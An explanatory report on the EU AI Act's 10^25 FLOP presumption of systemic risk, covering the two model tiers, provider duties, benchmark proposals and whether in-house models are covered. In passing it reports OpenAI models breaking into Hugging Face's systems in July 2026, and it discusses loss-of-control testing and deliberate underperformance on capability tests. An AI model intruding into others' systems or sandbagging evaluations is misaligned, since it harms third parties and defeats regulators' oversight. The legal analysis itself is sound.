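# The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP presumption of systemic risk

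## What the AI Act regulates and what the 10^25 figure does

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. If a company trains a general-purpose AI model (the kind that powers a chatbot or a coding assistant) with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model ranks with the most advanced in existence and therefore carries "systemic risk". The company must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure.

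A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The rule concerns the total number of these steps used to train a model. (Hardware makers use FLOPS to mean operations per second, a measure of speed that the legal test does not use.) The figure 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum every second, nonstop, they would need about 40 million years to do that many.

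### Two tiers of general-purpose model

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants or software that reads medical scans. A model is the trained component inside such a product, and other companies may build one model into many products that its maker never sees. Tristan Marcelin explains in *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline from the European Parliament's research service, that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules on models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added them during the negotiations, and they now form Chapter V.

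Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream products. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The definition contains no numerical threshold, so a small developer may not be able to tell whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (the Guidelines), issued on 18 July 2025, give an indicative criterion meant to be easier to check. Under this criterion, a general-purpose model is one that was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (text, including code, or speech), or images or video from text.

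The 10^23 FLOP figure is based on Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to qualify. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training computation is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one FLOP figure can replace separate limits on size and data. Developers typically use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The Commission had suggested a lower value in its public consultation, but raised it after deciding that several of its reference models, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover.

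The Commission chose language, images and video because it judged that models generating them have broad abilities. It reasons that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It considers image and video generators narrower but still flexible enough to count. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for breadth of ability, and it allows exceptions. A model above the compute threshold is not a general-purpose model if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it is one if, exceptionally, it is general and competent across many tasks.

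The worked examples in the Guidelines show that the exceptions exclude many kinds of model. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on broad text from the internet is likely in scope. One trained with the same amount of computation only to transcribe speech is out, although it generates text and exceeds the compute threshold for scope. Models that turn text into speech, sharpen images, fill in damaged pictures, write music or produce sound effects are also out, provided that they can do not much else competently. Chess engines and weather models are out both because their tasks are narrow and because they do not produce the kinds of output the criterion lists. The criterion mentions generating images from text, which an image sharpener need not do, so that example does not quite fit it, but the model is out of scope either way. Short versions of the test can be narrower than the Guidelines. The European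 Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, for example, mentions only models that generate language.

The second tier, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, begins at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher. The legislature itself wrote this figure into the Act. The European Commission's official online copy of *Article 51* lists two routes into this tier. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the first route, the law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The provider (the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the Union market under its own name) may try to show otherwise.

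The 10^25 figure lets the Commission apply the systemic-risk duties to a very large model without first proving what the model can do, and developers can know in advance when to expect those duties. Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, so a weather model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside the rule. The Commission can also decide to apply the duties to a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

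### The duties in each tier

Every provider of a general-purpose model has a basic set of duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to keep technical documentation, which it must give to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and to supply separate information to companies that want to build the model into their own products. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the trained parameters), architecture and usage information public, are exempt from both documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish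 the training summary.

The European Commission's questions and answers on the Guidelines set out four duties that Article 55 adds to the basic ones for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and must document the results. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including risks from developing the model as well as from selling or using it. It must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The open-source exemptions do not apply to these models, so a developer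 who publishes the weights must provide the same documentation as one who keeps them secret, and must appoint a representative if it has no base in the EU.

Systemic risks are large-scale risks. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples including chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts, whose safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers that use other methods must convince the Commission that those methods are adequate. Neither route gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which means being treated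 as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Only following a harmonised European standard provides that presumption, and the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models, according to the 21 October 2026 version of Marcelin's timeline.

### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the sole enforcer of Chapter V, while national authorities share the enforcement of many other parts of the Act. The Commission's AI Office does this work from day to day. It receives notifications, talks to providers and investigates. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a particular model. The panel first met shortly before August 2026.

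The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, so Article 3(47) treats every mention of it in the Act as a mention of the Commission. A provider that reports an incident to the AI Office has therefore reported it to the Commission. A decision that a model carries systemic risk is also the Commission's, and a provider can challenge it in the EU's courts.

### Which texts bind

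The articles and annexes of the Act are law, binding in every member state without national legislation. The recitals explain what the legislature intended. They are not binding by themselves, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site.

The Guidelines rank lower still. The European Commission states in them that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It adds that it will base its enforcement on them but assess each case individually. This makes the Guidelines the best available indication of how the AI Office will act. A provider that thinks the Commission has misread the Act can follow its own reading but risks having to defend it in court.

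The two compute figures differ in legal force. The 10^25 presumption is in Article 51(2), so a provider cannot dismiss it as the Commission's opinion, and the Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a formal measure that Parliament or the Council can block. The 10^23 figure is the Commission's interpretation of a recital that is itself not binding. It could change when the Guidelines are next revised, and the Commission says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. A developer with a model near 10^23 FLOP should therefore look closely at what the model can do, while the compute calculation matters much more for a developer near 10^25.

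### Dates, and what changed in 2026

The duties took effect a year before the means of enforcing them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, Chapter V applies from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models. From that day, providers had to meet the basic duties and, where their models qualified, the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The Commission promised that in the interim, the AI Office would treat a company that had signed the Code of Practice but not yet carried out every commitment in it as acting in good faith.

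The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the Commission's AI Act help site, it can request information and access to a model for evaluation, order providers to mitigate risks, fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover, and request that they restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the same answer, the AI Office had already spent the first year in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, still regards these as its first tool, and intends to use the formal powers where dialogue is not enough. This is a statement of intent and does not limit the Commission's powers.

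Providers of general-purpose models that were on the Union market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extra time depends on each model's launch date, not the company's. If a company launched one model in June 2025 and another in October 2025, both above 10^25 FLOP, only the October model has been subject to the full set of duties since its launch.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring and safety components in regulated products, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, it replaced only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. It did not change Article 51 or the 2027 deadline for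 older models. Press and business commentary often describes the amendment as a postponement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal note of 20 November, calls that description incomplete, and for general-purpose models it is wrong.

The consolidated text confirms this. The European Commission's online version of the Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026, flags every passage that the amending regulation added or altered. Article 51 has no flag, so the presumption still begins above 10^25. The Commission can still change that number by delegated act, since the amended Article 97 lists Article 51(3) among its powers. The Commission's undated fact page describes the threshold as "currently under review".

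## High-impact capabilities: the legal test behind the figure

A model belongs in the systemic-risk tier because of its capabilities, and its training computation is only evidence of them. Article 51(1)(a) covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The numerical threshold is in Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

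### From computation to systemic risk

Article 3(64) sets the bar for high-impact capabilities at the level recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and a model qualifies by reaching or passing that level. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which here means the products and services that other companies build on a model.

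Article 51 therefore presumes high-impact capabilities from training compute, and classifies models with those capabilities as posing systemic risk. *Recital 111* describes cumulative training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", judged by the state of the art when the Act entered into force. Under the recital, the threshold is "initial" and should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks. Any threshold or benchmark should strongly predict a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

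The evidence for the approximation is good but not perfect. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's science service), Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) note that performance rises with training compute along a power law, which they call a solid empirical trend and not a strict law. Performance also depends greatly on the quality of the training data, which a FLOP count does not capture. But a developer can estimate compute in advance, whereas the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release, as the legislature acknowledges in the same recital.

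The inference from capability to risk is a legislative judgement, which a provider cannot refute with a benchmark score. In the recital, the legislature reasons that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with those capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks. How much room this leaves for a highly capable but harmless model is disputed.

### A relative test and a fixed number

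The group of "most advanced" models changes with every major release. In the Guidelines, the European Commission says it expects the level that counts as high-impact to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. When a provider disputes the presumption, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Its *General FAQ* from late 2024 similarly ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" and to others with an equivalent impact.

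The threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it, so it matches the legal test less closely as the most advanced models improve. In the *General FAQ*, the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and it counted only a handful of companies developing models with systemic risk. By April 2026, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. His article *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) describes the figure as reflecting the technology of two and a half years earlier. As leading developers advance, more of the models above 10^25 will be ordinary ones.

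Better algorithms can cause the opposite error, where a model below the threshold has high-impact capabilities, because they let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. This alone does not put a small model among the leaders, because the largest developers can use the same improvements in larger training runs. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matches the leading models only if its developer has an advantage the largest developers lack, or if extra computation no longer improves the leading models much.

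Two hypothetical companies show how the law treats each error. Alder trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on poor data, and the model falls far behind the leading ones. Birch trains a model with only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but it uses better data and a better method, and its model matches the leading ones.

Alder's model probably doesn't meet the test in Article 3(64), but the law presumes that it does. Alder must notify the Commission and, if it wants to leave the tier, provide evidence that the presumption is wrong for its model. The Commission will weigh how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a company at 3 × 10^25 FLOP has a harder case than one at 1.1 × 10^25. It will also consider other information about the model's capabilities, including benchmark scores.

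No presumption applies to Birch's model, but the model can still meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which does not depend on the presumption. According to the Guidelines, a model enters the systemic-risk tier as soon as it meets that condition, and its provider must then comply. Read literally, this means Birch has systemic-risk duties from the day its model matches the leading ones. But the Commission states in a footnote that, until it adds benchmarks or changes the thresholds by delegated act, only two compute-based requirements can trigger the duty to notify. These are the 10^25 threshold and a requirement for modified versions of models that already have high-impact capabilities. Birch may therefore have duties under Article 55 without having to notify the Commission, and it has no official score to check its model against. In practice, the Commission can address this by designating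 the model. It can also designate models whose impact comes from their reach.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a relative test creates a moving target problem, because each new generation pushes older models out of the "most advanced" group even though the older models' risks and uses have not changed. They add that if progress stalls and many models bunch together, it becomes impossible to say which are the most advanced.

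The objection is sound as a reading of Article 3(64), but the presumption weakens it. A model's training compute does not fall with age, so a model above 10^25 FLOP continues to meet Article 51(2) however much newer models improve. The Commission's Guidelines describe how to contest the classification when notifying and how to request reassessment of a designation, but they describe no routine way for a notified model to leave the category once newer models have overtaken it. The fixed number therefore keeps old models in the category, but it also brings in new ones that were never among the most advanced.

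### Whether high capability is enough

On the simpler reading of Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities is a model with systemic risk, and nothing more needs to be proved. Hacker and colleagues accept that the wording suggests this at first glance, but they consider high-impact capabilities necessary, not sufficient. In their view, a model must also present a systemic risk that satisfies each part of Article 3(65). Otherwise, they argue, the law would cover any model among the most advanced, even one whose near-perfect guardrails left it posing no such risk.

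The text of Article 51(1) supports the simpler reading, because it classifies a model that meets "any" of the listed conditions, and point (a) mentions only capabilities. The reasoning in Recital 111 also supports this reading, as does Recital 112. Under Recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in its online edition of the Act, a model that meets the threshold should be presumed to be a model with systemic risk, whereas Article 51(2) presumes only the capabilities. The Commission applies the simpler reading in the Guidelines, where either condition in Article 51(1) is enough for classification.

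Article 52(2) is the best textual support for Hacker and colleagues. It lets a provider argue that its model, although it meets the requirement, exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and so should not be placed in the tier. If capability settled the matter, a provider could succeed only by showing that its model lacks the capability. The Commission accepts in the Guidelines that the provision goes further, writing that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks but that there may be cases where they do not.

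The two positions therefore differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Under the Commission's approach, a model's capability puts it in the tier, and the provider may then try to show that the risk is absent. Hacker and colleagues treat the risk as part of the test itself, so a regulator acting against a company like Birch would have to establish it. The Commission's approach fits the text better, because Article 52(2) describes the harmless model as an exception for the provider to prove.

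The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to leave the systemic-risk tier, because the model still poses risks that someone must keep assessing and mitigating. Otherwise, a provider could use its safeguards to escape the legal duty to maintain them.

That leaves the provider of a highly capable model few arguments, and the Commission gives no example of one that would succeed. Limited distribution might be one, since Article 3(65) requires a risk that can spread at scale, and under Recital 111 thresholds and benchmarks could take account of how a provider markets a model and how many users it may affect. But help with a biological weapon can be dangerous even with few users, so the argument could fail even for a narrowly released model.

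Hacker and colleagues also find three possible meanings of the requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. If the phrase refers to a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or disinformation, hardly anything qualifies, because older models present the same categories. If it refers to a level of risk, a danger qualifies when the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or more severe. If it covers any risk from abilities that the most advanced models happen to have, including plain text generation, false statements and large-scale discrimination could count as systemic too.

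They would prefer the broadest meaning but conclude that the one based on levels prevails. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with capability. Article 51's links to benchmarks and compute would also make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. It troubles them that, on this reading, a danger equally grave in old and new models is not systemic. They cite image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make sexualised fakes of real people. They propose that the Act define systemic risk without reference to the frontier and state separately, as a policy choice, which models carry the extra duties. A compute threshold could help make that choice, to spare small companies or to give developers a clear rule.

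### Measuring capability directly

Whichever reading prevails, someone has to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose doing this with existing tests. Their study is one of six external studies that the Joint Research Centre commissioned to inform the Commission's work, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They leave open whether their method would be suitable for legal classification.

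Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options each. GPQA-diamond contains questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH level 5 is the hardest tier of a mathematics test, and HumanEval tests short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test whether a model can act as an agent and carry out longer software and machine-learning jobs with tools. For these two, they recommend smaller subsets to avoid any test that costs more than about $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run.

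They combine the results into one score using a statistical method called principal component analysis. For each benchmark, they take the results of many models, subtract the average and divide by the spread, so that tests on different scales become comparable. The method then finds the weighted mix of benchmarks that varies most across the models. They interpret that mix as general capability, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others.

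As a demonstration, they ran 33 models on the first four benchmarks, with data from February 2025, and obtained a formula for the score. The formula takes each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1.

The formula multiplies the MMLU-Pro result by 2.60, the GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, the MATH level 5 result by 2.30 and the HumanEval result by 1.98, then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

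An average model in the table scores zero. The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator would choose as the borderline case. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose score sets the threshold at 0.99.

The scores of three models in the study show how the formula works. The last column uses the rounded formula above, so its values differ slightly from the study's 1.83, 0.99 and 0.52.

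| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.51 |

For Llama 3.1 405B the sum is 1.90 + 1.17 + 1.04 + 1.64 − 5.25, or about 0.51. It scores almost the same as GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. Most of its shortfall comes from GPQA-diamond, where it trails GPT-4o by eight percentage points, which lowers the sum by 0.26. DeepSeek-V3 scores slightly lower than GPT-4o on HumanEval, but its higher scores on mathematics and GPQA-diamond far outweigh that difference.

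Suppose Alder's model earned the Llama scores and Birch's the DeepSeek scores. With GPT-4o as the reference, Birch's model has high-impact capabilities and Alder's does not, the reverse of what the compute threshold indicates. But Hobbhahn and colleagues say that by July 2025 a more realistic reference would have been OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their table includes neither, but it does list o1-preview, with a score of 2.79. If the regulator required that score, neither Birch's model nor Alder's would qualify. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, and only two score at least as high as o1-preview.

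Most cases therefore depend on which reference model is chosen, and that choice cannot be made statistically. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the choice to the enforcement authority, to be made on legal, policy and risk grounds. They recommend a threshold that separates the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest, so someone must first decide which models count as most advanced.

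Their method does rank models consistently. They used Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, to measure how much the order changed under different disturbances. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the benchmark results still gave a tau of 0.91. Removing any one benchmark gave between 0.91 and 0.93, and calculating the weights from only three of the 33 models gave 0.81 on average. The four weights are nearly equal once put on a common scale, so a simple average of the results would produce much the same ranking.

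Even if the ranking of models is stable, a small error could change how a model near the threshold is classified. Mistral Large scored 0.94 against GPT-4o's 0.99, and 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. The smallest random error the study tested was larger, at 2.5 points. The data also have flaws. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom because it repeatedly ran out of its text allowance before answering. The small, older Llama 2 7B is listed at 73% on the hardest mathematics, well above GPT-4o's 48%, which is very unlikely to be correct. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in some missing entries statistically, and they call the exercise a proof of concept that a real scheme would have to repeat far more rigorously.

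The proposal would test models in stages, with illustrative cut-offs, so that weak models don't have to take every test. A model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would drop out at the first stage. The second stage sets cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, and only models that pass it would take the remaining tests. The wording leaves unclear whether a model fails this stage by missing one cut-off or only by missing both. Llama 3.1 405B scores 35.9% and 45.2%, so it misses only the first, and a legal version would need to be more exact.

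### How long the benchmarks last

A benchmark stops being useful for this purpose once the best models all score near the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. In 2025 they suspected that HumanEval was already saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close. A perfect result on all four tests in their formula yields 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini had 3.11 in February 2025. It had scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH level 5, so those two tests could add only 0.17 more. The formula could still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but nearly all the room left to distinguish among strong models was in GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro.

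By 2026, one of the basket's two tests of agents, SWE-bench Verified, was also in doubt. OpenAI, which had promoted the benchmark, published an audit that February concluding that it no longer measured coding ability well. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and at least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, rated the test "Flawed" that September. The 2025 demonstration had left out both agent tests, so the study offers no worked formula for the kind of ability they measure.

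Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this problem. They recommend revising the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months, with advice from an expert group. They accept that a higher threshold would remove some models from the high-impact group.

Providers might also try to score badly on purpose, because a low result would let them avoid a set of legal duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores, and would specify the testing procedure in detail. If the regulator got a much better result using the provider's stated method, the regulator's result would count. They expect concern for reputation to deter most cheating, since a published low score makes a product look weak. That seems reasonable for a company selling a flagship model, but less so if only the regulator sees the results.

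### Testing for danger as well as ability

In a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous if, for example, it readily helps with cyberattacks. He proposes a "dual trigger" for classification that would consider both general capability and a demonstrated tendency towards specific harms.

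Testing would have two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take a set of capability tests that need few resources, along with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed a warning sign or were intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnostics would then take more resource-intensive tests for particular dangers. Human testers would still have to look for weaknesses that fixed questions miss.

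The proposal only partly fits current law. Article 51(1)(a) covers only models with high-impact capabilities, so a dangerous model of middling ability would not qualify. The Commission could bring such a model into the systemic-risk tier only by designating it, if it found an equivalent impact. Safety benchmarks could help support that finding, but a good safety score would rarely help the provider of a frontier model get it excluded from the tier. Many safety benchmarks measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, and refusal results largely from safeguards, which the Commission does not accept as grounds for exclusion.

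Vanschoren acknowledges that the tests are also at an early stage. He considers those for cybersecurity quite mature and those for manipulation and loss of control the least developed. For loss of control, he points to the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. He says it doubles about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and in May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Safety tests can therefore become outdated as quickly as capability tests, and Vanschoren recommends updating them on the same six-month cycle.

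### No official benchmark so far

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 51 names no benchmark in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act adding one since.

It did not seem to be an early priority either. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarizes an internal note seen by the news service MLex. It lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and "systemic-risk criteria" among the items the Commission had moved down the list. That phrase could mean capability benchmarks or the criteria for designation, and it was uncertain whether the lower ranking ruled out adoption in 2026. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission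 had not committed to updating the threshold either, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

For now, benchmark results serve as evidence in individual cases. According to the Guidelines, a provider that disputes the presumption should supply actual or forecast scores. The Commission does not prescribe which tests to run, how to run them or what score would be low enough.

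## Deciding who must notify: developers, modifiers and in-house models

The duty to notify falls on a model's provider, which Article 3(3) defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Individuals and public authorities can be providers, as well as companies. The duty applies regardless of location, so a laboratory in California that puts a model on the Union market has the same duty to notify as one in Paris.

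A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available on the Union market. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying it, for payment or free of charge, for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity.

### Who counts as the provider

In the Guidelines, the European Commission applies these definitions to common arrangements, with the warning that each real case needs its own assessment.

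| Arrangement | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A firm develops a model and releases it in the EU | That firm |
| Firm A has firm B develop a model, and A releases it | Firm A |
| A developer uploads its model to an online repository that another company hosts | The developer |
| A consortium has several organisations build a model and releases it | Usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |
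| A developer supplies its model to a firm on the Union market, which builds it into a product | The developer (the firm may be the provider of the product) |
| A developer supplies its model outside the EU, and the customer launches a product containing it in the EU | The developer, unless it clearly excluded the EU, in which case the customer |

A firm that orders a model from a contractor must therefore notify, although the contractor has the figures for the computation used. The firm needs a contract that gives it those figures early, because the two-week notification period can begin before the main training run.

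A developer can place a model on the market without handing over a copy of it. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include downloads, software libraries and copies installed on a customer's own machines. Access through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers, also counts, as does building the model into a website's chatbot or a mobile app.

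A provider must notify once it knows that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be months before release, yet Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but the final text contains no significant explanation. A company that plans a European release should assume that it must notify in advance. It is less clear whether a company that has not yet decided on a European release must do the same.

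### Developers that exclude the EU

The last row of the table covers a developer that does not sell in Europe but whose customers do. The Commission considers the model to be on the Union market as soon as a customer launches a product there that contains it, and by default the developer is the provider. Declining to sell there is not enough to avoid this. The developer must have excluded distribution and use of the model in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products meant for the EU. Orrick identifies this as an addition to the consultation draft.

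If the developer has excluded the EU, the provider is the company that built the product. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), another law firm's note, describes that company as disregarding the developer's prohibition and having to assume its obligations.

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and forbids its use in the EU. A Dutch software firm builds the model into a legal research tool anyway and sells the tool in the Netherlands. On the Commission's reading, the Dutch firm is the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and protect it against theft, although it trained nothing and may not know how much computation the developer used. Most firms in its position couldn't do this, so the rule mainly deters them from using such models.

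The rule has a weak basis in the text of the Act. Article 3(3) requires a model's provider to have developed the model or had it developed, but the Dutch firm developed only the product. The Commission justifies its reading by the need to make every general-purpose model used in the Union comply with the Act. That is a reasonable aim, but a firm that challenged the reading in court would have a serious argument.

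### Models that stay inside the company

The Commission also treats some models that no outsider can use as placed on the market. Its list includes models used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to screen every request to its public chatbot could meet the first condition, and one that uses it to sort job applicants in Dublin could meet the second.

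These conditions come from Recital 97, which exempts a company from the duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission went further by treating all other in-house models as covered, which does not follow from the exemption.

The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published that September by the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) uses the case to argue that the Act may cover models a company never releases. She considers the question especially important because AI companies use their own models to help develop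 new ones, often internally. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be.

The other side has a good case based on the Act's wording. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out both readings. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who place AI systems on the market or "put them into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, the same provision mentions only placing on the market. The legislature therefore applied a phrase covering in-house use to systems but not to models. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Recital 97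 makes the duties apply once a model is placed on the market. On this reading, Chapter V imposes no duties for a model that never leaves the company, however much computation went into it.

Pistillo finds the better reply in another sentence of Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful work inside a company on its own, because staff need an interface, and a model that runs experiments needs tools, data and permission to use them. Once the company adds these, it has built a system, and the recital brings the model within the rules. He also points out that, on the narrow reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

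He is more cautious about reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover any use in a company's own business. Another EU law, Regulation 2023/1115, defines commercial activity to include such use, but applying that definition here would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The argument from integration still depends on a recital, which cannot change an article. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a reading of Recital 109 that would widen a research exemption beyond what Article 2(6) allows. A company could use the same principle against him by arguing that Recital 97 reintroduces in-house use, which Article 2(1)(a) left out for models. The outcome would depend on whether a court thinks the recital explains "placing on the market" or expands it. Even if Pistillo is right, the exemption for harmless internal processes still applies,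 so a model that only summarises a company's own meeting notes would remain exempt.

Location also matters, because putting a system into service for one's own use means use "in the Union". Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret that phrase. An internal system available to staff in a Dublin office fits it much better than one available only to staff in San Francisco.

A company might also rely on the research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, by comparison with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small, controlled laboratory research more lightly than research aimed at developing a product. A model deliberately trained with a flaw so that researchers can study it would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model that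 improves the training of the company's next commercial model probably would not. He accepts that the line is blurred, since a scientific result may later become part of a product, and that some purely scientific projects are very large. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development only before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, so it does not apply to later use.

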